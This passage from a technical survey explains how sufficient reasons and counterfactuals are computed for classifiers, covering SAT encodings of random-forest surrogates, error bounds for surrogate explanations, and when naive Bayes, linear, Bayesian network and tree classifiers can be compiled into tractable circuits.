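1. Collect neighbours of the instance, meaning instances that differ from it in at most r features. They come from the dataset if it is available and from random changes to the instance if not.
2. Label each neighbour with the classifier's output.
3. Train a random forest on the labelled neighbours.
4. Translate each tree into clauses.
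5. Add clauses for the majority vote.

Boumazouza and colleagues chose forests because they imitate the classifier well and still have compact encodings. Their example uses the congressional voting data from earlier sections. A neural network guesses a member's party from 16 votes and labels one member a Democrat. The surrogate for this decision has three trees:

| Tree | Predicts "Republican" if the member voted |
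|---|---|
| 1 | for aid to El Salvador, and either against duty-free exports or for the physician fee freeze |
| 2 | for the fee freeze, and either against the synfuels cutback or for the South Africa export act |
| 3 | for the MX missile and education spending but against the synfuels cutback, or else against the missile but for the crime bill and aid to El Salvador |

The encoding of a tree has one clause for each path to a "Democrat" leaf, stating that the member doesn't follow that path. The first tree has two such paths. A member follows one by voting against aid to El Salvador, so its clause is "for El Salvador aid". A member follows the other by voting for the aid, for duty-free exports and against the fee freeze, so its clause is "against El Salvador aid, or against duty-free exports, or for the fee freeze". A new variable y₁ is true exactly when both clauses hold, and y₂ and y₃ are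 defined the same way for the other trees.

The forest predicts "Republican" if at least two of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are true. There are only three pairs to write down here, but "at least five of ten" has 252 groups of five. Standard encodings keep the number of clauses manageable by adding variables that hold a running count instead of listing every group.

### Explanations as conflicts between clauses

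The solver receives *hard* clauses, which it must satisfy, and *soft* clauses, which it may drop. The hard clauses encode the forest and require a positive outcome. Each soft clause states one feature value of the instance. If the forest classifies the instance as negative, the clauses can't all be true.

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is a set of clauses that can't all be true, but could be if any one were dropped. If we count only the soft clauses, a MUS is a minimal set of feature values that rules out a positive outcome, so it is a sufficient reason for the negative one. A *minimal correction subset* (MCS) is a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. With yes/no features, removing a value amounts to flipping it, so an MCS is a counterfactual. To explain a positive decision, we require a negative outcome instead.

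The admissions classifier has five hard clauses: "W or F", "W or E", "W or G", "F or G" and "E or G". For the rejected student with good grades and nothing else, the soft clauses are "not W", "not F", "not E" and "G". "Not W" and "not F" together contradict the first hard clause, and "not W" and "not E" contradict the second. These two pairs are the sufficient reasons found earlier. Dropping "not W" resolves both conflicts, and so does dropping both "not F" and "not E", which gives the two counterfactuals.

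The member of Congress had voted against aid to El Salvador, the fee freeze and education spending, and for the MX missile. All three trees predict "Democrat", and there are three sufficient reasons:

- against the fee freeze and against aid to El Salvador
- against aid to El Salvador and against education spending
- against the fee freeze, against education spending and for the MX missile.

The second reason doesn't include the missile vote, although the third tree uses it. That tree requires a vote for aid to El Salvador if the member voted against the missile, and a vote for education spending if the member voted for the missile. It predicts "Democrat" in both cases.

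The counterfactuals are the minimal hitting sets of these reasons. The forest would label the member a Republican if the member changed both votes in any of these pairs:

- fee freeze and El Salvador
- fee freeze and education
- El Salvador and education
- El Salvador and the missile.

All of this is exactly true of the forest. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the forest imitates the network with 91.66% accuracy near this member, so some of it may be false of the network.

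### Ten trees and tens of thousands of counterfactuals

For the main experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues trained binarized networks that each recognise one handwritten digit, and other neural networks for three smaller datasets. Each surrogate had ten trees with a maximum depth of 24. The table shows averages over the explained instances.

| Classifier | Forest's accuracy | Variables | Clauses | Encoding time | Counterfactuals | Time to list them |
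|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 98% | 1,979 | 5,540 | 1.05 s | 35,790 | 21 s |
| Digit 2 | 93% | 2,172 | 6,050 | 1.06 s | 63,916 | 42 s |
| Digit 5 | 99% | 2,481 | 6,856 | 1.11 s | 99,174 | 78 s |
| Digit 6 | 96% | 2,270 | 6,293 | 0.92 s | 79,520 | 51 s |
| Digit 8 | 95% | 2,059 | 5,727 | 0.86 s | 4,846 | 2.4 s |
| SPECT | 99% | 2,758 | 7,921 | 1.21 s | 204 | 0.12 s |
| MONKS | 98% | 2,883 | 8,146 | 1.56 s | 15 | 0.03 s |
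| Breast cancer | 82% | 6,069 | 16,907 | 2.50 s | 947 | 1.5 s |

These formulas are small for a modern SAT solver, which can handle millions of clauses. Explaining a forest is still hard in the worst case. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* proves that computing one sufficient reason is complete for Dᴾ, a class that contains all of NP. But with ten trees, the solver usually found its first explanations almost at once. Listing all of them took longer, and some searches for digits 2 and 5 reached the ten-minute limit, so those lists may be incomplete.

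A list of 99,174 counterfactuals is too long to read, so Boumazouza and colleagues rank explanations, for example by how short they are or how many neighbours share them. They also score each feature by the share of explanations that contain it. In the voting example, El Salvador is in three of the four counterfactuals and the missile is in one. On about 100 digit images, the most important features by this score matched SHAP's in 20% to 46% of cases. This doesn't show which method is right, because the score measures how often a feature appears in explanations, while SHAP measures its average effect.

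The main evidence that the forests resemble the classifiers is their accuracy, which is hard to interpret. Boumazouza and colleagues don't say whether they measured it on neighbours left out of the training data. Each digit forest had about 200 neighbours on average, and ten deep trees can reproduce most of the labels of 200 training images without being accurate on new ones. High accuracy is also easier to reach when one class dominates. About nine in ten MNIST digits are not an 8, so a surrogate that always predicts "not an 8" would be right on about 90% of the whole dataset, though its accuracy among a particular image's neighbours could be higher or lower.

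The figures also cover very different regions. The neighbours of a digit were images that differed from it in at most 250 of 784 pixels. More than 10²⁰⁰ black-and-white images meet that condition, nearly all of them noise. For the three smaller datasets, every instance counted as a neighbour, so these surrogates weren't local. The 82% for breast cancer measures how well one forest imitates the network over the whole dataset.

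Boumazouza and colleagues point out that binarized networks have an exact encoding, so in principle a solver could have tested some of the forests' reasons more directly, by checking them against the networks themselves. They report no such check. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) gives the same results for the digits, also without this check. Boumazouza does say in the abstract of her thesis, *Modèles prédictifs & raisonnement avec les explications* (2022), that the surrogate needs to ensure fidelity.

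### How wrong a surrogate's reason can be

Even a fidelity of 95% on fresh neighbours would leave a lot of room for error in a single reason. Let ε be the share of the neighbourhood on which the forest and the classifier disagree, and let c be the reason's coverage, the share of the neighbourhood that matches it. The forest gives the explained class to every match. If the classifier gives a match some other class, the two therefore disagree on it. Such exceptions make up at most ε of the neighbourhood, while the matches make up c, so

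share of matches that are exceptions ≤ ε / c.

If the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 5% of the neighbourhood and a reason covers 10% of it, the reason could be wrong on half of the inputs it covers. If the reason covers 5% or less, it could be wrong on practically all of them. If the disagreements are spread evenly, it is wrong on only 5% of the inputs it covers, but an overall fidelity score doesn't show how they are spread. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* contains a similar warning that a rule's error can grow when measured only on the inputs the rule covers.

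Longer reasons can be wrong on a larger share of their matches because they cover fewer instances. If both values of every feature are equally common and the features are independent, each additional feature halves the coverage, so a reason with five features covers about 3%. In the voting example, the forest disagrees with the network on 8.34% of instances. A two-vote reason that covers a quarter of the neighbourhood could therefore be wrong on a third of its matches, and a three-vote reason that covers an eighth could be wrong on two-thirds. The digit papers don't report the length or coverage of their sufficient reasons, so readers can't calculate the bound from the published figures. The researchers could have reported c, since it is essentially one of the scores they used for ranking, the share of neighbours with the same explanation.

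The surrogate "admit if W and G" misclassifies two of the 16 possible students, so ε is 12.5%. For the student with good grades and nothing else, "no work experience" is a sufficient reason for rejection under the surrogate. This reason covers half of all students, so it can be wrong for at most 25% of those it covers. It is wrong for one of these eight students, the first-time applicant with good grades and a pass in the exam, whom the classifier admits without work experience (0.6105). The surrogate's only counterfactual is to add work experience. This also changes the classifier's decision, but the surrogate misses the other minimal change, flipping both F and E.

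The bound applies only within the neighbourhood, but the solver searches for reasons that hold for every possible input to the forest, including inputs far from its training data. A constraint that at most r features may change would exclude distant inputs and might make the reasons shorter.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that it is unclear how rigorous ASTERYX's explanations are with respect to the original model. It gives a more optimistic assessment of distance-restricted explanations, which FAME and VeriX+ compute. These explanations hold for the classifier itself within their region, but computing them requires access to the classifier's internals.

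### Checks that narrow the gap

The first step is to measure fidelity on neighbours that weren't used for training, and the precision of that estimate depends on how many are held back. If someone holds back 40 of 200 images and the forest agrees with the classifier on 38, the measured fidelity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. Averaging over 1,500 explained images gives a precise overall figure, but each explanation depends on its own forest, whose fidelity remains uncertain.

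Training a surrogate on more neighbours improves it only up to a point. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) gives sample sizes that bring a surrogate close to the best one of its type, but notes that even the best one may be far from the classifier.

One can also count the two kinds of disagreement separately. A reason for admission can only fail on students whom the surrogate admits and the classifier rejects. "Admit if W and G" admits no such students, since both of its errors are wrongful rejections. The bound for the reason WG is therefore zero, so WG guarantees admission by the real classifier too. The overall disagreement of 12.5%, with a coverage of 25%, would have given a bound of 50%.

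It is usually better to test the reason directly by running the classifier on random neighbours that match it. About 740 queries estimate its precision to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, as in the previous section. Testing 1,000 reasons with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once takes about 2,120 queries per reason. The evidence then comes from the queries, and the forest only supplies candidate reasons. It can still be useful because it supplies many at once, whereas Anchors returns only one rule.

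Counterfactuals are much easier to check. A single query shows whether the proposed change flips the classifier's decision. If k features change, another 2ᵏ − 2 queries show whether changing only some of them would be enough, which means two queries for each pair of votes in the voting example. At 1,000 queries a second, it would take under two minutes to check whether all 99,174 counterfactuals for an average image flip the digit-5 classifier's decision. The check matters because a minimal change lands just across the forest's decision boundary, where even a small error in the boundary can give the wrong class. These queries can't find counterfactuals that the forest missed.

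### Later hybrids

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) builds part of this checking into the tool. The surrogate is a single decision tree, encoded as one set of linear constraints per path. Numeric features stay numeric, and users can add conditions, for example that age may only increase. The tool then looks for the closest instance that meets the conditions and gets a different class from the tree. It can also handle partly specified instances, such as every applicant with a certain income.

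Users can have REASONX draw 10,000 random points from the region a contrastive rule describes and run the original classifier on them. State and colleagues justify this, like the bound above, by noting that the tree's fidelity can change substantially when measured on only part of a region. The points are drawn uniformly, so they don't reflect correlations between features. The tool also gives no estimate unless the rule fixes all categorical features and bounds all numeric ones.

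On five datasets about income and credit, local trees of depth three had fidelities from 87.4% to 99.4%. But high fidelity didn't always lead to an explanation. On the South German Credit data, fidelity was 95.2%, yet REASONX found a contrastive rule for only 65% of the instances. State and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary. A tree trained on such a neighbourhood can give every instance the same class and still have high fidelity. The neighbourhoods also kept all categorical features fixed, so the local explanations assume that those features can't change.

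REASONX can also use one tree for the whole dataset. On the income data, the rules from such trees had average precisions of 96% to 99%, compared with 89% to 93% for Anchors, and covered more than twice as many instances. But REASONX returned no rule for 8% to 30% of the instances, depending on the settings, while Anchors always returned one. REASONX skipped instances when the tree's prediction differed from the classifier's or its confidence was too low, which probably raised the average precision.

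*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* uses a solver, without a separate surrogate, to find the single rule with at most k features that best reproduces the classifier's predictions on a sample. The rule predicts the explained class for instances that match it and the opposite class for all others. With five features and 1,000 samples, the average error among matching instances was below 20% on 20 of 25 datasets. Anchors had a higher error on all 25, partly because it sometimes returned a rule for a different class from the one being explained. On 16 of the datasets, the solver took about 60 seconds on average, which was its time limit.

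The paper's formula for the number of samples is (2/t²) × [k ln d + ln(2/δ)], where d is the number of features. With that many samples, the chosen rule's overall error is within t of the best possible, with probability 1 − δ. For 60 features, k = 5, and both t and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 19,300 samples. The experiments used 1,000, which guarantees only that the rule's error is within about 22 percentage points of the best possible.

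*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes a sample-based method that computes explanations directly from the classifier's recorded outputs. If the method were applied to the 200 neighbours of a digit, none of those 200 outputs could contradict the reason it returned. A forest that misclassifies some of its own training images could return a reason that one of those outputs contradicts. But a forest also predicts labels for the images between the neighbours, though these predictions may be wrong.

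## Which Bayesian network and linear classifiers can be compiled

Encoding a surrogate makes sense only if the real classifier is too large to handle. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely when that happens for the simplest classifiers. A *linear classifier* gives each feature value a weight and outputs yes if the weights for an input add up to at least a threshold. Naive Bayes has this form when written in terms of the logarithm of the odds, and so does logistic regression, so the results on linear classifiers below apply to both.

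### Half the features set the limit

The merging algorithm turns a naive Bayes classifier with n features, each with at most b values, into a diagram with O(b^(n/2)) nodes, meaning at most a constant multiple of b^(n/2).

To see where the exponent comes from, suppose all features are yes/no and the diagram has tested i of them. There are then at most 2^i branches. The other n − i features can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts to the log-odds. Two branches can share a node unless one of these amounts brings one branch up to the threshold and leaves the other below it, so this level needs at most 2^(n−i) + 1 nodes. The first limit is small at early levels and the second is small at late levels, so the diagram is widest near the middle, with at most about 2^(n/2) nodes.

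Adding up all the levels gives a limit of about 3 × 2^(n/2) nodes:

| Yes/no features | Possible instances | Most nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | about 770 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 98,000 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.2 billion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The voting classifier's diagram has 630 nodes, not far below the limit for 16 features, so it is small mainly because there are only 16 votes. The 25-feature classifiers that Boumazouza and colleagues compiled averaged 8,626 nodes, about half the limit for 25 features. Naive Bayes classifiers with up to about 30 yes/no features should therefore always be easy to compile, but 60 features could be too many.

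Once compiled, a diagram of this size is quick to use. Shih and colleagues found all the sufficient reasons for one decision in about 0.02 seconds on average, both for the voting classifier and for one with 22 features. Of the 506 reasons they found across all voting records, 35 fix nine votes, 308 fix ten, 143 fix eleven and 20 fix more.

The limit is higher for *latent-tree classifiers*, which have hidden variables between the class and the features. For example, a disease might cause an infection that no test measures directly, and the infection might affect three test results. The diagram keeps growing until the algorithm has tested all the features below a hidden variable. The algorithm can merge branches only after that point, because until then they differ in more than their starting odds.

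The algorithm limits the growth by always choosing the hidden variable with the fewest features below it, a group that contains at most half of the remaining features. In the worst case, it has tested n/2 features and has b^(n/2) branches, and the next group contains half of the other n/2 features. Testing this group multiplies the number of branches by b^(n/4), so the limit is O(b^(3n/4)). With 40 yes/no features, 2^(3n/4) is about a billion, whereas 2^(n/2) is about a million.

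### Why compiling naive Bayes is NP-hard

Shih and colleagues don't expect a much better guarantee on compilation time, because a fast compiler could solve *number partitioning*. This NP-hard problem asks whether one can split a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Their proof turns any such list into a naive Bayes classifier:

1. Create one yes/no feature for each number a. A positive feature adds a to the log-odds and a negative one subtracts a. With logarithms to base 2, this happens if the false positive and false negative rates are both 1/(1 + 2^a).
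2. Set the prior probability to 0.5, so that the log-odds start at 0, and let the classifier answer yes only if they end above 0.
3. Each instance now splits the numbers into two groups, those with positive features and those with negative ones. The log-odds are the difference between the two sums.
4. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the log-odds. If no instance ends at exactly 0, half of all instances therefore get a yes. If some split has equal sums, its instances end at 0 and get a no, so fewer than half get a yes.
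5. Compile the classifier into an OBDD, count the positive instances in linear time and compare the count with half of the total.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the eight instances have log-odds of 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6. Only three are positive, so an equal split exists (1 + 2 = 3). For 1, 2 and 4, the log-odds are 7, 5, 3, 1 and their negatives. Four of the eight are positive, so there is no equal split.

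If compilation always took polynomial time, number partitioning would too, and P would equal NP. But number partitioning is difficult only when the numbers are very large. When they are small, one can go through the list and keep a short table of all the sums reached so far. The same idea works for compilation.

### Small whole-number weights

Suppose the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, and let W be the sum of their absolute values (not the work-experience feature). *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows that the classifier can then be compiled into an OBDD with O(nW) nodes in O(nW) time. Only the running total matters, so branches with the same total can share a node. The admissions decision, for example, has weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4, so its running total can take only the seven values from 0 to 6.

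Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, but they can be rounded and then scaled to whole numbers. For example, if a classifier has 100 yes/no features and weights between −5 and 5, rounded to two decimal places, multiplying the weights and threshold by 100 gives whole-number weights between −500 and 500. With the threshold included, W is at most 100,000, so nW is at most ten million, compared with the general limit of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for 100 features.

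Rounding can change some decisions. It changes each weight by up to 0.005, so the total of 100 weights can change by up to 0.5. If the threshold is a probability of 0.50, an instance with a probability between about 0.38 and 0.62 could switch class. The diagram is exact for the rounded classifier but not necessarily for the original. A developer can avoid this discrepancy by using the rounded classifier for the real decisions too. According to Shi and colleagues, this method can compile neurons with hundreds of inputs, whereas earlier methods could handle dozens.

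Large weights don't always lead to large diagrams. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) compares the conditions 3x + 2y + 4z ≤ 5 and 30,001x + 19,999y + 39,998z ≤ 50,007, where x, y and z are 0 or 1. Both fail only when z is 1 and at least one of x and y is 1. For a given feature order, a function has only one fully reduced OBDD, so the two conditions have the same diagram.

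### Weights that force exponential size

For some weights, no feature order gives a small diagram. Abío and colleagues present a proof of this for a family of functions that Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima described in 1994. The features form a grid with 2k rows and 2k columns. The feature in row i and column j has the weight

2^(j−1) + 2^(2k+i−1),

and the total must not exceed k(2^(4k) − 1). In the smallest case, k = 1, the four weights are 5, 6, 9 and 10 and the total must not exceed 15.

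In binary, each feature adds a single 1 for its column and a single 1 for its row. The total equals the threshold if every row and every column has exactly k positive features. Suppose we test the features in any order and stop as soon as the tested features come from k different rows or k different columns. Abío and colleagues show that, whatever values these features have, the others can be set so that the total equals the threshold.

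Branches with different running totals therefore can't share a node. The values that bring the smaller total exactly to the threshold would take the larger one past it, so the two branches must give different answers. Because k of the tested features have their own binary digits, the tested features can produce at least 2^k different totals, so every OBDD for the function has at least 2^k nodes.

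This lower bound is only 1,024 nodes for 400 features, but about 10¹⁵ for 10,000. In *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chubarian and Turán cite a stronger lower bound of 2^(c·n^(1−ε)) for linear classifiers with n features, from a 1997 paper by Takenaga and colleagues. When ε is small, this bound grows almost as fast as an exponential in n, so the upper limit of 2^(n/2) leaves little room to raise it.

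DNNF circuits have fewer restrictions than OBDDs and can be exponentially smaller, but compiling these functions into DNNF doesn't always help. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) uses a similar grid with n rows and n columns and proves that every DNNF for it has size at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0.

The proof relies on the fact that a DNNF with s gates covers the positive instances with at most s groups. Each group consists of all instances that meet one condition on some of the features and a separate condition on the rest, with at least a third of the features on each side. In de Colnet's function, choosing exactly one feature in every row and every column brings the total exactly to the threshold, and there are n! ways to do this. If two such choices are in the same group, combining the first part of either with the second part of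 the other must also give a positive instance. The combinations are positive only if they also have one feature per row and column. Few choices can be combined in this way, so each group covers a tiny fraction of the n! choices and the circuit needs exponentially many gates. SDDs and d-DNNFs are also DNNFs, so they need exponentially many gates too.

A naive Bayes classifier could represent any of these functions, but training is unlikely to produce one that does. With 400 features, the largest weight in the OBDD example is about 550 billion, and nobody can estimate a weight to 12 digits from a few thousand training cases. Abío and colleagues expect thresholds in industrial problems to be small enough for OBDDs of reasonable size.

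Even with the worst weights, a linear classifier has a compact encoding for a solver, but it may have no compact circuit on which counting is fast. Abío and colleagues split each weight into powers of two, so that 9x becomes 8x′ + x″, and add clauses that force x′ and x″ to equal x. An OBDD over the copies stays small because, when the weights are powers of two, the running totals on each level can take few different values. The resulting formula needs on the order of n² log a clauses, where a is the largest weight. The OBDD does not enforce the added clauses, so counting on it would include instances in which x′ and x″ differ. A solver can enforce them, but its searches may take exponential time.

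### Bayesian networks of any structure

In a general Bayesian network, features can depend on one another in many ways, and computing even one probability can take a long time. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) describes how such classifiers can still be compiled into ordered diagrams. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) describes a much faster algorithm, which skips features that can no longer affect the decision.

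Their algorithm starts from a *jointree*, a standard tool for computing probabilities in Bayesian networks. A jointree groups the variables into overlapping clusters and connects the clusters in a tree. The variables that two neighbouring clusters share are called a separator. Once the separator's values are known, the variables on one side are independent of those on the other. Zhang and Darwiche keep a connected part of this tree that contains the class and all the features, and call it the *feature tree*.

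The algorithm moves through the feature tree from the class outwards and sets the features group by group. Let u be the values set so far, v the values of the features beyond a separator and s the values of the separator itself, which must not include the class or any feature. The difference between the probabilities of classes A and B is then

Σ Δ(s) P(v | s), where Δ(s) = P(A, u, s) − P(B, u, s)

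and the sum runs over all possible values of s. Probabilities can't be negative. If there are only two classes and every Δ(s) is positive, A therefore wins whatever v is, and the algorithm doesn't need to look at the features beyond the separator. With more classes, it makes the same comparison between A and each of the others.

For example, suppose the separator is a single hidden variable, whether a patient has an infection. If Δ is 0.07 with an infection and 0.01 without one, the decision is settled. If the values are 0.07 and −0.02, the decision can still be B, but only if the remaining test results are more than 3.5 times as likely without an infection as with one. The algorithm never stops too early, but it may do unnecessary work because it continues even if no combination of results reaches that ratio.

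Zhang and Darwiche tested both algorithms on 554 problems from five networks, with at most 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. The 2019 algorithm solved 166 and the new one solved 492. One network, andes, supplied 344 of the 554 problems, so the success rates depend heavily on how well each algorithm handles that network.

They also compared the algorithms on four problems from the 2019 paper, all with 22 features from andes. These are two of them:

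| Class variable | 2019 time | 2026 time | 2019 nodes | 2026 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBG | 24,374 s | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 s | 1,936 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |

The new algorithm was about 800 times as fast on the first problem and 14 times as fast on the second. The circuits are tiny compared with the 4,194,304 possible instances, and they were already small in 2019, so the obstacle for these classifiers was the time needed to find the circuit.

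The time can still grow exponentially, because in the worst case early stopping never helps and the algorithm has to examine every instance. It left 62 problems unsolved, although none had more than 30 features. A naive Bayes classifier with 30 yes/no features never needs more than about 98,000 nodes, so the dependencies between features, as well as their number, affect whether compilation is practical.

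The new algorithm first builds a circuit for the instances outside a class, in which the inputs to each and-gate share no features. It then negates this circuit, which turns and-gates into or-gates and vice versa. The resulting circuit is or-decomposable, so complete and general reasons take linear time to compute. But it isn't an OBDD, so the fast OBDD tests for equivalence and monotonicity don't automatically apply.

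Unlike its predecessor, the algorithm can handle more than two classes. In an example from the paper, a classifier distinguishes three types of a disease using blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan is diagnosed with type 2. If the blood pressure were normal, the diagnosis would be type 1. A diagnosis of type 0 would require at least two changes, such as a low heart rate and normal blood pressure. Zhang and Darwiche find the changes that lead to type 0 by compiling the class "not type 0" and computing the necessary reasons why the patient belongs to it.

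### Explaining a linear classifier without compiling it

A classifier that is hard to compile can be easy to explain. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues find a shortest sufficient reason for a linear classifier by sorting the features and going through them once.

For the student with all four features positive, the log-odds of admission are 5.82, and the classifier admits students with log-odds of at least 0. The margin is therefore 5.82. Turning a feature negative reduces it by the following amount:

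| Feature | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|
| G | 5.57 |
| W | 5.38 |
| F | 2.23 |
| E | 1.33 |

A set of fixed features guarantees admission if the reductions from turning all the other features negative add up to no more than the margin. The four reductions add up to 14.50 before rounding, so the fixed features must account for at least 14.50 − 5.82 = 8.68. The greedy algorithm takes the features in descending order of reduction. G alone gives 5.57, which is too little, but adding W brings the total to 10.94, so the algorithm returns the reason WG. No reason can be shorter, because taking the largest reductions first gives the highest total for any given number of features.

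To list the other reasons, the algorithm goes back and leaves out features it had chosen, but only if the features still available can reach 8.68. Without W, it can still choose G, F and E (9.13). Without G, it can choose W, F and E (8.94). Without W and G, only 3.56 is left, so the search ends with exactly WG, WFE and FEG. The algorithm doesn't have to check separately that each reason is minimal, because the last feature it adds has the smallest reduction of those chosen, and the total was too low without it. Dropping any other feature would therefore also leave the total too low.

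The same numbers give the necessary reasons. Changing a set of features overturns the decision if their reductions add up to more than 5.82. No single feature is enough, but every pair except F and E is, and these five pairs are the necessary reasons found earlier.

For a categorical feature, the reduction is the current value's weight minus the lowest weight among the feature's possible values. A numeric feature needs a stated range so that the algorithm can find the worst case. If a higher income always helps, the worst case is the lowest income in the range, and the reason only has to include the condition that income is at least its current value. Widening the range can make the reason longer.

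In experiments on 37 datasets with up to 32 features, Marques-Silva and colleagues had their program list up to a million sufficient reasons for each of 94,174 decisions. It took 0.23 seconds per decision on average and never more than 12 seconds. A single reason took at most a few tens of microseconds, while Anchors took an average of 1.55 seconds per explanation.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also ran Shih and colleagues' compiler, which finished for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. This result makes compilation look worse than it has to, because the compiler accepts only yes/no features. They therefore replaced each categorical feature with one yes/no feature per value and retrained the classifiers, which turns 20 features of five values each into 100 features. A diagram with one branch per value wouldn't need this conversion. But even for the nine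 compiled classifiers, listing the reasons from the circuit took 4 to 20 times as long as the direct method, not counting compilation time.

Anyone who only wants sufficient reasons for a linear classifier's decisions therefore does not need to compile it, let alone fit a surrogate. Compiling is worthwhile for questions about the whole classifier, such as whether any decision changes when a bank raises its threshold from K to K + 1. If the weights are whole numbers, a decision changes only if some set of weights adds up to exactly K. Abío and colleagues use this connection to the *subset sum* problem, a close relative of number partitioning, to show that some OBDDs must be large (assuming that NP differs from co-NP, the class of problems with short proofs of "no"). Finding out whether a protected feature ever matters is just as hard. If the feature has a weight of 1 and the threshold is K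 + 1, it matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly K. Counting the positive instances is also hard, because the count can be used to solve number partitioning, as shown above.

### Small diagrams that are almost right

If an exact diagram is too large, one can compile a smaller one that sometimes disagrees with the classifier. Chubarian and Turán show how to do this for tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature can depend on the class and on one other feature. For any ε > 0, their algorithm builds an OBDD that disagrees with the classifier with probability at most ε when inputs are drawn from the Bayesian network's own distribution. The OBDD's size and the time to build it are polynomial in the number of features, the number of digits in the probabilities and 1/ε.

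For ordinary naive Bayes, the nodes on each level of the exact diagram represent different running totals. A node with a higher total accepts everything a node with a lower total accepts, and possibly more. The algorithm goes through the nodes in order of their totals and keeps a node only when the probability of acceptance has risen by a small factor, 1 + δ, since the last node it kept. It redirects every arrow to a discarded node to the next kept node with a higher total. The errors can build up over the n levels, so δ has to be roughly ε/n. The algorithm finds the nodes to keep by binary search, so it never has to build the exact diagram.

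One such step reduces the admissions classifier's diagram, with the order W, F, G, E, from seven nodes to five. The classifier admits students with both W and F if they satisfy "G or E", and students with W but not F if they satisfy "G". The step redirects the second group to the node for "G or E". The smaller diagram therefore also admits repeat applicants with work experience, a pass in the exam and poor grades, whom the original rejects. This is one of 16 possible combinations, but the naive Bayes model gives it a probability of only 0.85%.

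Because the algorithm only redirects arrows to higher totals, the approximate diagram accepts every student the real classifier accepts, and possibly some it rejects. If the diagram rejects every student who matches a set of feature values, the classifier does too, so a sufficient reason for rejection read from the diagram always holds for the classifier. A reason for admission may not. In the five-node diagram, work experience and a pass in the exam guarantee admission, but the real classifier rejects one of the four students who match. Applying the same method to the opposite decision gives guaranteed reasons for admission, because the resulting diagram rejects every student the classifier rejects, and possibly some others.

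Unlike an approximate diagram, a local surrogate can err in either direction, and someone has to estimate its error rate from a sample of neighbours. The diagram also covers the whole input space, so all its explanations come from the same model. But building one requires the classifier's parameters, and the limit on its errors depends on the Bayesian network's distribution of inputs, which may differ from that of real applicants.

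Chubarian and Turán prove their result but report no experiments, and a polynomial bound can still be impractically large. Their method also relies on running totals, which many other classifiers don't have. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) proves lower bounds on the size of approximate d-DNNFs, so allowing some errors doesn't make every function easy to compile.

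## Which tree ensembles and neural networks can be compiled

A linear classifier adds up one weight per feature, so an OBDD for it only has to track one running total. Random forests and neural networks combine the outputs of many small classifiers that use the same features. Each small classifier may be easy to compile, but the circuit for the combination can be too large to build.

### Decision trees

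A decision tree with yes/no features converts in linear time to a d-DNNF, a tractable circuit. The conversion replaces each node that tests a feature X with "X and A, or not X and B", where A and B are the circuits for the two branches. No instance satisfies both X and "not X", so the or-gate is deterministic. A and B don't test X again, so the and-gates are decomposable. Each node becomes three gates, so a tree with 1,000 tests becomes a d-DNNF with about 3,000 gates.

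A tree's necessary reasons are also easy to find. The decision changes only if the instance reaches a leaf of another class, which means changing the features that disagree with the path to that leaf. A tree with yes/no features therefore has at most one necessary reason per leaf. However, Darwiche notes in his tutorial that finding a shortest sufficient reason is intractable even for decision trees.

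A tree with numeric features may test the same feature twice on one path, for example by checking whether a person is under 40 and then whether they are under 18. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) relies on a weaker condition, which allows repeated tests as long as each one concerns only values still possible at that point. Trees meet this condition once their numeric features are split into intervals, and computing complete reasons still takes linear time.

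Replacing the intervals with yes/no variables can cause errors. Suppose a bank approves everyone under 40, and an encoding has one variable each for "under 18", "18 to 39" and "40 or over". The formula for approval is "under 18, or 18 to 39". Not being 40 or over guarantees approval, but this reason is lost because the formula is false when all three variables are false, even though no real age makes them all false. Requiring exactly one variable to be true creates a different problem, because every reason then has to rule out the other intervals explicitly. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows that an encoding suitable for satisfiability isn't automatically suitable for computing sufficient reasons, and proposes one that is. Ji and Darwiche instead treat age as a single variable with several values. This helps with large forests,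 which according to Darwiche can split a feature into thousands of intervals.

### Majority votes in random forests

A forest of three trees can represent the admissions classifier. The first tree votes to admit students with work experience (W), the second votes to admit students with good grades (G), and the third votes to admit first-time applicants who passed the exam (F and E). A student needs two of the three votes, so the forest admits exactly the students who satisfy WG, WFE or FEG.

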